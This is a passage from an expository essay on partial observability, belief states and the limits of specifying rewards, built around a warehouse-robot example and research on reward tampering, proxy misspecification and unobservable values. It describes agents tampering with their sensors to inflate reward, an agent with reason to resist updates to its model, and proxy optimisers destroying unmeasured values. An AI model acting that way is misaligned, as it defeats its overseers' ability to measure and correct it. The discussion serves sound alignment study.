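So far the robot has taken whatever readings it was given. An agent that can choose what to observe may be able to separate states that its ordinary observations merge. A test that costs 0.5 and reveals the contents gives the robot the value of full sight minus the price:

7 − 0.5 = 6.5

The test removes a loss of 3, so it is worth running if the test itself adds less than 3. The robot also has to remember the result until it handles the crate, so active sensing usually needs some memory.

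The value of sensing can be hard to see one step at a time. Suppose each reading from the 80% sensor costs 0.5. A first reading on its own never changes what the robot does, so a robot that judged each purchase by its immediate benefit would not buy one. But if the first reading is "sturdy", a second is well worth having. If the first is "fragile", one more can't make the robot sure enough to go fast, and it can stop there. On this plan the robot buys 1.5 readings per crate on average and earns

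5.24 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 4.49

That beats the 4 it would earn without sensing. It also beats the 4.24 it would earn by buying both readings every time.

In the framework that Kaelbling and colleagues use, actions generally both change the world and supply information, so sensing actions are not a separate category. They give the example of a robot that learns it is in a dead end by crashing. The warehouse robot could likewise handle a crate fast and listen for breaking glass. For a single crate this is useless, because the robot learns the answer too late. But suppose crates came in batches of n, with each batch equally likely to be all sturdy or all fragile. Handling the first crate fast and then acting on the result would earn 7n − 17 on average per batch, compared with 4n for handling every crate slowly. By the owner's table, handling the first crate fast is therefore the better policy for batches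 of six or more.

The same arithmetic applies to a test that can do damage. Suppose shaking a crate reveals what is inside but breaks fragile contents with probability d, and has no other downside. Each breakage leaves the owner 34 worse off than careful handling would, and half the crates are fragile, so the value of shaking is 7 − 17d. Shaking is worthwhile only if d is below about 18%. If the damage would be irreplaceable, the agent cannot make up the loss on later crates, and the best policy may be to remain ignorant.

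Measuring something can also change it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone mapping the route of an unfinished road while the builders read the map and deliberately build a different route, so the map is always wrong. An agent whose measurements or predictions affect people faces a milder form of this problem, because it learns how they behave when someone is measuring them.

### Wrong models and small memories

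The proof that belief states lose nothing assumes what Kaelbling and colleagues call "a complete and correct model" of the world. A mistaken model can make extra information harmful. Suppose the robot believes its 80% accurate sensor is right 95% of the time. It goes fast after a single "sturdy" reading and earns 3 per crate, less than the 4 it would earn with no sensor. A robot that wrongly treats two copies of the same error as independent evidence also earns 3. This is consistent with the rule that information never lowers the best attainable value. The best policy would ignore the reading, but the faulty model leads the robot to a different policy.

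Agents that learn by trial and error often have no model from which to compute a belief state. Sinha and colleagues explain that these agents commonly use either a window of recent observations or a recurrent neural network, which updates a fixed-size summary at each step. Neither is guaranteed to keep the information the agent needs. For example, a window of the last ten images will drop a label that the robot saw eleven images ago.

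Even with a correct model, an exact belief state may be far too large to use. A set of 100 crates, each either sturdy or fragile, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, more than 10³⁰. If the crates are independent, 100 numbers are enough to describe the belief state, but if they are linked in complicated ways, there may be no such shortcut. Choosing the best action is also hard. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), solving the problem exactly is PSPACE-hard for tasks of fixed length, so no known method does it efficiently, and undecidable for tasks without end, so no algorithm solves every case.

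Practical planners therefore approximate, and an approximation can undo the benefit of active sensing. *Belief-State Engine* describes one approximation, QMDP, that treats the world as fully observable after the current step. If the warehouse robot can also wait, at a penalty of 0.1, QMDP values waiting at 6.9, because it treats the contents as visible from the next step, and values the test at only 6.5. The robot waits, but this reveals nothing, so the calculation gives the same result at every step and the robot never runs the test.

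An agent need not preserve everything in its history. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) studies maps that compress an unlimited set of histories into a few internal states. An agent using such a map can act near-optimally if the histories it merges give its actions similar long-run values, even when the compressed states don't predict one another properly. A crude map, such as one that sends every history to the same state, can perform arbitrarily worse. As with merging states, the main question is whether the discarded detail affects the value of the agent's actions.

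Sometimes designers want an agent to forget. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learned about unsuitable candidates. They also note that safety tests in simulation work only if the agent can't tell a test from the real world, which requires it to forget whether it has been in a simulation before. The owner in the crate calculations cares only about what happens to the crates. When people also care what an agent knows about them, a longer memory is not necessarily better by their values.

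The hardest case is an agent inside a world larger than itself, because it may be unable to represent the true world even as one possibility. *Embedded Agency* lists what can then go wrong when the agent updates its beliefs in the ordinary way: its probabilities may oscillate forever, they may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden facts may be poor.

A small example shows the first of these. Suppose the robot has no sensor, learns after each delivery what was inside, and considers only two hypotheses, that 90% of crates are sturdy or that 10% are, when in fact half are. Whenever it has seen at least two more sturdy crates than fragile ones, it is nearly certain of the first hypothesis and handles every crate fast, scoring an average of −10 per crate. Whenever it has seen at least two more fragile crates than sturdy ones, it is nearly certain of the second. It keeps switching between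 the two, however many crates it sees, because neither hypothesis is true. Adding the hypothesis that half the crates are sturdy would solve the problem here, but an agent much smaller than its world can't include every hypothesis it might need.

### The limit set by the history

The sensors still set a limit that perfect memory and reasoning would not remove. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) ask, for instance, whether a self-driving car with only cameras has a minimum collision rate, whatever software it runs. They derive an upper bound on expected reward for any policy that acts on the sensors' observations, even one that uses the full history of observations and unlimited computation.

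For a single decision, their bound combines the best reward attainable without observing anything with how much information the sensor carries about the state. The bound can be far above the true limit. For the 80% crate sensor, the version based on Shannon information gives a value of 10, which even a robot with full sight could not reach, while the true limit is 4. The bound is more useful for comparing sensors on a particular task. If a policy using one sensor scores above the upper bound for another, the first sensor is better for that task, even if neither is better for every task.

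Let V_H be the best value that any policy could attain if the agent kept its whole history and chose well what to observe. The representation loss then has two parts:

V_full − V_Z = (V_full − V_H) + (V_H − V_Z)

Part of the agent's loss comes from what it never finds out, and the rest from what it finds out but fails to keep. When the robot takes two readings and remembers only the latest, its loss of 3 divides into 1.76 from the first cause and 1.24 from the second. A better memory can remove the 1.24, but reducing the 1.76 would take a better sensor, more readings, a test or asking a person. Some of the loss from the first cause may be permanent if it depends on facts that no experiment reveals.

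The second part depends on training as well as memory, since training can shape the summary. For given sensors and available actions, the limit that holds for every learning algorithm is therefore the highest V_Z of any summary that fits in the agent's memory.

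## When the goal can be written only in the agent's own features

So far the robot has maximised its owner's table, and every loss came from what it could not see or remember. An agent that sees everything can still fall short if its objective cannot express what matters to the owner.

Suppose the robot has a perfect scanner and a good memory. When a crate arrives, the robot observes the scanner's reading ("sturdy" or "fragile"). While handling the crate, it observes an image of its own arm moving fast or slowly. It can remember the reading and choose the right speed, which is worth 7 per crate to the owner, so its representation loss is zero. The designers give the robot a *reward function*, here a rule that assigns a number to each observation, and the robot maximises the total.

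No such rule reliably produces the right behaviour, because none makes the right policy the only optimal one. The robot can't influence the scanner's reading, so only the numbers attached to the two images affect its choice. If the image of fast handling has the higher number, the robot handles every crate fast and the owner gets −10 per crate. If the image of slow handling has the higher number, the robot handles every crate slowly and the owner gets 4 per crate. If the numbers are equal, the robot is indifferent between all its policies, including the right one.

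### Rewarding what the agent sees

Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, argues for a general version of this problem. Turner supposes that the designers have an ideal judge, a function that takes an image from the agent's camera and returns what a moral and intelligent person would think of it after long reflection. This is not enough, because many states of the world produce the same image. A black image could come from a good situation or a bad one, and a picture of people dying might be real or a perfect forgery. Turner concludes that there may be no reward on single observations that makes good behaviour optimal for an agent that plans far ahead and finds the optimal policy.

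The effect of a reward function also depends on what the agent can do. A reader's summary of the post describes a robot that should gather all the blue blocks in a room. Rewarding it for blue in its camera image may work if it can only pick up and move blocks. If it also has a brush and blue paint, it has easier ways to fill its view with blue. Turner therefore treats alignment as a property of a reward function in a particular environment.

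Turner notes that the argument does not apply to methods that score whole trajectories, such as training from human comparisons of recorded behaviour, and that scoring recent observations together probably doesn't help in the real world unless a very large number are included. Two are enough in the warehouse, where the designers can give a reward of 1 for "sturdy" followed by fast handling and for "fragile" followed by slow handling, and the robot then earns the owner 7. Turner also expects richer observations to ease the problem, and notes that it disappears when the agent sees the full state, at least in a deterministic world with finitely many states. If rewards can depend on actions, designers can then give 1 for the action that the desired policy takes in each state and 0 for any other.

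Full sight does not make every wish expressible, however. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study rewards that depend only on the current step, for agents that see the full state. An example adapted from one of theirs has a robot that drives down two aisles. The owner wants it to keep left in both or right in both, so that people can predict where it will be. Suppose that a reward makes both of these policies optimal. Writing l₁ and l₂ for the rewards for keeping left in each aisle, and r₁ and r₂ for keeping right, the two totals must be equal:

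l₁ + l₂ = r₁ + r₂

The two policies that switch sides earn l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. These add up to the same amount as the two optimal totals. Neither can exceed the optimum, so both equal it. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

The designers can add the side the robot last used to its state, or they can reward only "left in both", since the owner is happy with either side. The second option makes this result less worrying for alignment, because an agent needs only one good policy. Another of their theorems is more troubling and supports Turner's point about environments. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments that share the same states and actions, yet have no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know exactly where the agent will work can therefore be unable to write a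 suitable reward, even when the agent sees everything.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

One commenter on Turner's post replied that designers can make the reward depend on the agent's internal model of the world, so they don't have to work out which sequences of images go with good outcomes. The agent has to build an accurate model, and the designers have to identify the good and bad states in it.

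Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner is replaced with a microphone that detects breaking glass, and the robot can muffle the microphone. A robot that values signals scores 10 for handling a crate fast if the microphone registers nothing, −30 if it registers a breakage, and 4 for handling the crate slowly. It muffles the microphone, handles every crate fast and scores 10 per crate. A robot that values modelled states has the same sensors and the same numbers, but applies the numbers to the contents of the crate. Its model predicts that muffling the microphone will not reduce breakage, so it values the same plan at −10 per crate and handles the crates slowly for 4.

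*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares three possible inputs to a reward function: the latest observation, the full history and the agent's belief state. In the paper's example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but it sees only four nearby squares of its grid. Visiting a certain square in effect tapes a small picture of a diamond to the agent's camera. If the reward counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area, the best plan is to cover the whole camera with pictures and then go to the goal area.

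A reward function defined on the full history can prevent this whenever some deterministic policy performs the task reliably. The history records exactly what the agent has done, so the function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the grid, it would reward one step up, then steps to the right, then a stop. Everitt and colleagues concede that this has little practical use, since anyone who can write such a reward function could usually program the policy directly.

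Belief states are more convenient than histories because they already summarise the history in the form that the agent uses to plan. A reward function based on histories can still express every task that one based on belief states can, because belief states contain no information that the history lacks. A reward function based on belief states also has to match the model's encoding. One model might store 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour in an agent with the second, and further training could turn one encoding into the other. An agent that foresees such a change may have a reason to resist updates to its model. Designers can remove that reason by having the agent plan as if its present model will stay in use.

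The proposal to reward belief states comes from *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011). In its first example, the world has three yes-or-no variables. The agent observes two and gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches the third. It can also set its own observations to any value. Its expected utility is the probability that its guess is right, which is 0.5 if it knows nothing and higher if it can infer the third variable from the other two. One of the variables departs from its usual pattern 1% of the time, so the agent needs genuine observations to keep its estimates accurate and does not overwrite them. In a fully predictable world, the agent would lose this incentive to preserve its observations once it had learned the model. Hibbard gives two examples but no general proof.

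Designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what they want it to look for. In Hibbard's example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". If the learned model contains no such variable, or contains two, the agent fails or has to keep searching. Hibbard thinks that people who build agents for the physical world can usually give descriptions that match something in the model, such as a person's name, address and photograph.

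Rewarding modelled states therefore moves the limit from what the camera shows to what the model represents. If an owner cares about broken contents, the robot's model must represent broken contents. In the comments, Turner doubts that a learned model would distinguish even diamonds from other things clearly enough for a machine that maximises the amount of diamond in the world. A commenter replies that an imperfect boundary might still lead to a lot of diamond if the machine does not exploit the errors at the edges. Turner suggests that their remaining disagreement is about how hard it would be to prevent such exploitation, and the commenter is more optimistic.

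The arguments so far assume that an agent maximises the function its designers write. Turner no longer accepts that premise and holds that rewards in training shape an agent's internal computations without specifying its goal. De Font Reaulx proposes that rewards serve as evidence about a hidden quantity, which is the agent's real target. On either view, a trained agent could come to care about something its reward function does not include, so limits on what the designers can express do not necessarily limit the agent's goals. The earlier arguments apply most directly to systems that calculate a written objective and choose actions to maximise it.

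### Learning from demonstrations with the wrong features

Designers who can't write down an objective can instead show the agent what to do, but the agent still has to interpret the demonstrations using its own features. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) calculate how much worse the learner can perform when its features differ from the teacher's.

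In their model, each state s has a list of k features, φ(s), and the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w*·φ(s)

The weight vector w* has length 1. The learner works with Aφ(s), where the matrix A may select some of the features or give only combinations of them. Its policy can still depend on the full state, so the mismatch restricts only the goals it can represent.

The effect of a policy π on the features is

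μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]

which is the expected discounted total of each feature. The true value of the policy is then w*·μ(π). A teacher who knows the true reward demonstrates a policy π_T, and the learner looks for a policy π_L that produces the same totals in its own features, so that Aμ(π_L) is close to Aμ(π_T).

Some differences between policies are invisible to the learner, because A turns them into zero. These differences form the *kernel* of A. The *teaching risk* is the most that an invisible difference of length 1 can matter to the true reward:

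ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

Equivalently, it is the length of the part of w* that lies in the kernel. It ranges from 0, when the learner can observe everything that affects the reward, to 1, when it can observe none of it.

Suppose there are two features, punctual deliveries and intact contents, with w* = (0.8, 0.6). Three learners each have a single feature:

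| What the learner sees | Invisible direction v | Teaching risk w*·v |
|---|---|---|
| The first feature only | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| The sum of the two | (1, −1)/√2 | 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14 |
| 0.8 × first + 0.6 × second | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 |

The third learner can't tell the two features apart, but this does no harm because it misses only changes that leave the reward unchanged. The first learner has the same number of features but can't detect whether the contents are intact.

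Haug and colleagues prove that a low teaching risk makes imitation safe. Let D be the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and let σ(A) be the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector at right angles to its kernel. Their Theorem 1 is that if the learner matches the teacher to within ε in its own features, the gap between their true values is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) × D

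The proof separates the difference between the two policies' feature totals into a visible part, at right angles to the kernel, and an invisible part inside it. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A), and since w* has length 1, it changes the value by less than that. The invisible part has length at most D and changes the value by at most ρ times its length. If D is 5 and each learner matches the teacher perfectly, the three learners in the table can fall short by at most 3, about 0.7 and 0, respectively.

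When the risk is high, even perfect demonstrations may fail. Haug and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves left or right along a row of five cells. The cells' rewards are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each cell is a separate feature, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of them. The learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. That cell's reward is 0, so all of w* lies in the kernel and the risk is 1.

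The best policy heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step once it gets there. If the teacher demonstrates this policy, the learner can match everything it sees either by doing the same or by heading left and alternating between the first two cells, which averages −0.75. The teacher can avoid the worst outcome by demonstrating a worse policy, which heads for the middle and then alternates between the third and fourth cells. A learner with a deterministic policy will then average either 0.25 or, if it picks the mirror image, −0.25. More demonstrations of the same policy would not help, because the learner has no feature that distinguishes left from right.

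### When fewer features are enough

According to Proposition 1 in the same paper, if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal for every reward that the learner can write in its own features, except the trivial reward of zero everywhere. This result depends on the proof's assumption that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary, so it is not a general limit on objectives.

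Suppose the achievable feature totals form a disc of radius 1 and the true weights are w* = (0.8, 0.6). The best point is then (0.8, 0.6), with a value of 1. A circle has only one outward direction at each point, so only one reward, up to scale, makes this point the best. A learner that sees and maximises only the first feature ends up at (1, 0), with a true value of 0.8. A learner that maximises the unweighted sum of both features ends up at about (0.71, 0.71), with a true value of about 0.99.

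In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the boundary has corners. Every policy's totals are an average of the totals for finitely many deterministic policies, so the achievable set is a polygon or its equivalent in more dimensions. Many different rewards can make the same corner the best. If the set is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the best point is (1, 1), and a learner that maximises the sum will choose it. Its teaching risk is still 0.14, but it loses nothing. The learner that sees only the first feature is indifferent between (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it could lose as much as 0.6.

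The row of five cells also has corners. Suppose the learner can detect only the rightmost cell instead of the middle one. The other four cells still account for much of w*, so the teaching risk is about 0.77. But an agent that maximises its visits to the rightmost cell heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, which is the best policy under the true reward, even though the agent's objective uses one feature instead of five.

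Proposition 1 therefore fails in finite problems such as this one, which are the kind Haug and colleagues define at the outset. A positive teaching risk means that a loss is possible but not certain. Their experiments fit this reading. In grids with 100 features, learners often did well even at fairly high risk, and their results varied less as the risk fell. High risk also mattered less when the agent discounted the future only slightly, because it then had time to reach a good cell even if it was far away.

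Their Theorem 2 does not need the smooth boundary. It states that, for some reward in the learner's features, the truly best policy falls short of the learner's optimum by at most

D × ‖A‖ × ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. If A is scaled so that this factor is 1, the bound is 0.75D at a risk of 0.6 and about 0.14D at a risk of 0.14. An objective written in imperfect features can thus come close to endorsing the right policy, provided that little of what matters lies in the kernel. The teacher can lower the risk by adding a sensor for part of what is missing, and the paper gives an algorithm for choosing which feature to add.

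### When the objective leaves out something people value

The teaching risk limits the loss, but the limit is proportional to D, the range of outcomes the agent can bring about. A more capable agent usually has a larger D, so the same gap in its features allows a larger loss. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, gives conditions under which a loss must occur and can be arbitrarily large.

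In their model the state of the world consists of L attributes, and the human would like more of each. Three assumptions define the problem:

- The human's utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a floor b_i, below which it cannot fall.
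- The robot's proxy is continuous, increases with each of J attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest. The robot keeps changing the world, always through possible states, so that the proxy approaches its maximum or grows without limit.

If the world settles into a stable state under these conditions, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

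Their main theorem shows that maximising an incomplete proxy of this kind is disastrous if, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for any such proxy, any omitted attribute and any utility level, however low, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that the robot eventually drives utility to that level or below. The condition is also necessary, since without it there is some incomplete proxy that a robot could maximise while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

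An example with two attributes shows how the losses grow. Let x be speed and y be care, with x + y ≤ 0, so that beyond a certain point more of one means less of the other. Let the owner's utility be

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y)

so that extra speed or care is worth less the more of it there already is. The best possible state is x = y = 0, with a utility of −2. The proxy counts only speed, so the robot reduces care to its floor:

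| Floor on care | Final speed | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| −3 | 3 | −20.1 |
| −5 | 5 | −148.4 |

Optimizing the proxy can raise utility at first. If the warehouse starts out too cautious, at x = −1 and y = 1, utility rises from −3.1 to −2 as the robot speeds up, and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy can include only two of these. Whichever two they include, utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level.

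The example depends on diminishing returns. If the owner's utility were 2x + y, every unit of care that the robot traded for speed would raise utility by 1, and leaving care out of the proxy would never do harm. The paper's sufficient conditions for the theorem include a form of diminishing returns, in which the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Many human values probably work like this, since few people would give up all their safety for speed. The low floor is harder to judge because it depends on how much damage the robot can physically do.

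The theorem holds for every algorithm that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum, and in this respect it resembles the limit set by merged states. But here a more effective optimiser makes matters worse, whereas a robot that stopped early might leave the owner better off. (A proxy that includes every attribute can also fail, for instance by weighting them wrongly, but the theorem does not cover that case.)

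### Two remedies for an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell go on to analyse two remedies, with the added assumptions that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth.

The first is for the robot to keep the omitted attributes at their starting values. If the proxy equals the human's utility with those attributes held fixed, the two agree in every state the robot can reach, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This doesn't guarantee a large gain, or any gain at all. In the example with speed and care, the robot would have to keep care at 1, so speed could not rise above −1 and nothing would improve. It is also unclear how a robot can hold constant something that its objective cannot refer to. Designers could restrict all changes to the world, but according to the paper, this would probably be difficult to do robustly.

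The second remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. These checks guarantee nothing on their own, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of some attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the first check. The safest choice is therefore never to switch the robot on.

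The human can do better if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one that the proxy counts. The human can then choose the J attributes that currently offer the most utility per unit of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for small enough changes, any increase in that proxy also increases the human's utility. The human has to update the proxy before the robot leaves the region where this holds, so the robot must change the world slowly enough for people to react and must leave them able to change its objective.

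When the two attributes are speed and care, the human begins by rewarding speed, because at x = −1 a small increase in speed is worth about 2.7 per unit, compared with about 0.4 for care. At x = 0, the best possible state, both are worth 1 per unit and the human switches the robot off. With more attributes, the guarantee ends once the J + 1 most valuable ones are equally worth increasing, which may happen well short of the optimum. With the two remedies combined, the world converges to the human's optimum if each new proxy contains the attributes that are currently most and least valuable and the robot keeps all the others fixed.

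The robot never has a complete objective. The human compensates by observing all L attributes and judging which matters most at the moment. An owner who never opens the crates could not correct a proxy that ignores broken glass.

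## Values that depend on things the agent can never detect

An owner who never opens the crates could still open one to check what is inside. Some things people value are harder to check, and a few may be impossible.

Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a charity that fights malaria in Africa. She will probably never see the person whose life she saves, but she could travel there or pay someone to find out how people are doing. Her reward is *imperceptible* because her observations don't include it, though she could estimate it by experiment. If Alice instead cared about the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster, a deity with no effect on anything anyone could observe, her reward would be *unobservable*, because no experiment could provide evidence about it.

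A reward can be imperceptible even when the agent sees the full state. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see every ball and bin, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell good sorting from bad until it weighs some balls.

### Two worlds that look the same

Kosoy's example of an agent whose observations never change shows why no agent can learn to serve a reward it can't observe. In a concrete version, a machine has two levers and a screen that is always blank. One lever pleases a deity and the other displeases it. The agent knows that the reward is 1 for each step the deity is pleased, 0 for each step it is displeased and ½ in the starting state, but it doesn't know which lever is which. Each pull determines the deity's mood regardless of earlier pulls, so no mistake is permanent.

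Let the discount factor be 0.9. The starting state contributes 0.5, and a pleased deity at every later step contributes 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so an agent that knew the right lever would earn 9.5.

| Policy | If the left lever pleases | If the right lever pleases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Always pull right | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Flip a coin each time | 5 | 5 | 5 |

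No policy can improve on the last column. The screen is blank in both worlds, so any agent pulls each lever with the same probability in both. Whichever lever it pulls, the deity is pleased in one world and displeased in the other, so the two worlds' rewards for that step add up to 1. Any policy's totals in the two worlds therefore add up to 2 × 0.5 + 9 = 10, whereas the totals from the best policy for each world add up to 19. The shortfalls add up to 9, so the agent falls short by at least 4.5 in at least one world.

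Making the agent more patient does not help. With a discount factor of 0.99, the informed agent earns 99.5, while any other agent averages 50. The objective is not at fault either, since it refers to exactly the right states.

### Which benchmark the agent falls short of

An agent can turn a hidden reward into one that it can compute. After each history h, it replaces the reward of the true state s with the average over the states it considers possible, as an agent that plans with belief states does:

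ER(h) = E[R(s) | h]

Kosoy calls this the perceived effective reward. For any policy, the expected total of ER equals the expected total of R, because averaging over the states that fit each history, and then over histories, gives the same result as averaging over everything at once. ER therefore ranks all policies in the same order as R. With the levers, ER is ½ at every step, so every policy has an expected total of 5.

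The replacement does change the agent's *regret*, which is its expected shortfall from a reference agent that knew the true environment from the start. With the true reward, the regret is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. With ER, it is zero, because the reference agent knows which lever works but has to score the result as if it didn't know.

Whether the agent counts as limited therefore depends on the benchmark. Every policy for the levers is optimal by expected utility, given what the agent could know, but does badly by regret. In the notation used for memory and sensing, V_H is 5 and V_full is 9.5, since a full description of the situation would include which lever works. V_full was useful for the crates because the owner could use it to work out what a scanner would be worth. No scanner exists for the deity, so nobody can use the gap of 4.5 to decide whether to buy one. A designer can't use the gap to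 choose between learning algorithms either, because all of them have the same average regret.

A third benchmark is the worst case. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards pass through a monitor, such as a human supervisor, which either reveals the true reward or hides it. If the supervisor goes home, the task stays the same but the agent no longer sees how well it is doing. In the paper's example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which it gets.

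Suppose the snake is worth −10, the gold 5 and the treasure 20, and the agent thinks the treasure is 60% likely. Going left then has an expected value of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, so an agent that maximises expected utility goes left. Kazemipour and colleagues instead define the best policy as the one that would be optimal if every reward that can never be observed took its lowest possible value. Their agent takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

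They have a practical reason for this pessimism. Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that unfamiliar actions are good, and an agent that did so here would keep going left forever in search of a reward it can never see. Their algorithm makes enough attempts to find out whether a reward is observable and then assumes the worst. This guarantees a minimum reward, but exploration can't settle the choice between 5 for certain and a gamble worth 8 on average, because that depends on the owner's attitude to risk.

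### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

The problem with the lever example is that its model gives different rewards to two states, "pleased" and "displeased", that the agent can never tell apart. To fix this, Kosoy attaches rewards only to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state specifies, for every course of action, the probability of each sequence of observations that would follow, so two situations with the same probabilities for every course of action are the same instrumental state. The pleased and displeased deity therefore become one state with one reward. The healthy and the sick person in Africa remain two states, because the agent could tell them apart by visiting.

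Kosoy also requires the reward to be *affine*, which means that it respects mixtures. For any instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p,

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν)

For example, suppose a robot handles components that it can test with heat or with pressure, but either test uses up the component. For a single test, an instrumental state consists of the probability of passing the heat test and the probability of passing the pressure test. The owner values a component at 1 if it would pass both tests or fail both, and at 0 otherwise.

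In one delivery, half the components would pass both tests and half would fail both. In another, half would pass only the heat test and half only the pressure test. This owner values the first delivery at 1 per component and the second at 0. But each test has a 50% pass rate in both deliveries, and nobody can run both tests on the same component. So a component drawn at random from either delivery is in the same instrumental state, (½, ½), which can't have a reward of both 1 and 0.

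An affine reward avoids the contradiction because it has to satisfy

R(1, 1) + R(0, 0) = R(1, 0) + R(0, 1)

and the owner's values do not. The general argument is that a mixture of instrumental states is empirically indistinguishable from a lottery over them. If an agent values lotteries at their expected value, as the standard axioms of rational choice require, it has to value the mixture in the same way. Otherwise its reward depends once more on something that no experiment could reveal.

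Kosoy's Theorem 1 connects these rewards to experiments. An experiment here is a policy π that may also choose to stop, and that stops eventually with probability 1 in every environment. Afterwards a bounded function r assigns a score to the history h that the experiment produced. The theorem states that a reward R on instrumental states is continuous and affine exactly when some such experiment satisfies

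R(μ) = E[r(h)], where h is the history from running π in state μ

The experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward of the state in which it began. Suppose an owner values each component at the average of its probabilities of passing two tests. The robot can flip a coin to choose a test, then score 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score is right on average, but a single run can be wrong. For example, a component that would pass only the heat test has a value of ½, but every run scores it 0 or 1.

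One direction of the theorem is easy. For a fixed experiment, a mixture of states produces the corresponding mixture of histories, so the average score is affine. It is also continuous, because an experiment that is sure to stop can depend only slightly on the distant future. For the other direction, Kosoy approximates the reward with experiments that look further and further ahead, and has the agent choose at random which one to run.

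Continuity excludes some values that people might want to keep. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes someone who gets a utility of 10 if they ever press a button and −10 if they never do. However many days pass without a press, they may still press it the next day, so no experiment that is sure to end can estimate this value. The post defends allowing such preferences. An agent can still assign a probability to ever pressing the button and update it daily, which is enough to make decisions.

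Even when an agent can estimate a reward, doing so may destroy some of what it values. Kosoy imagines Clippy, an AI that wants paperclips, working levers that control machinery inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see whether the metal inside has become paperclips, but opening it makes the machinery thrash about and ruins whatever it has made. Clippy has to look now and then to learn which levers work, but must keep the shutter closed most of the time for any paperclips to survive.

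Kosoy proves that learning can succeed despite such losses when the agent sees the full state, every mistake is reversible and the experiments have a bounded expected length. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the average regret per step falls to zero at least as fast as the cube root of 1 − γ, up to a logarithmic factor. The comparable bound for a reward the agent perceives directly uses a square root, so it shrinks faster.

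### Learning without seeing the loss

A separate field, *partial monitoring*, studies the same difficulty in a simpler setting where actions have no lasting effects. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, describe it as a game played over n rounds. In each round, an adversary picks an outcome and the learner picks an action. The learner knows the loss and feedback tables, but during play it sees only the feedback. Its regret is its extra loss compared with the best single action in hindsight.

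Their example is a spam filter. A wrong guess adds 1 to the filter's loss, a right guess adds nothing, and the filter gets no feedback on either. It can also answer "don't know", which adds c to its loss and reveals whether the message was spam. Without that third option, the game has the same structure as the two levers. The filter's loss when all n messages are spam and its loss when none are add up to n, so at least one of the two is n/2 or more.

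Learning is possible if feedback can reveal the *difference* in loss between actions. Write ℓ(a, i) for the loss of action a under outcome i, and Φ(c, i) for the feedback from action c. The game is *globally observable* if, for every pair of actions a and b that could each be the best choice, some function v satisfies

Σ_c v(c, Φ(c, i)) = ℓ(a, i) − ℓ(b, i) for every outcome i

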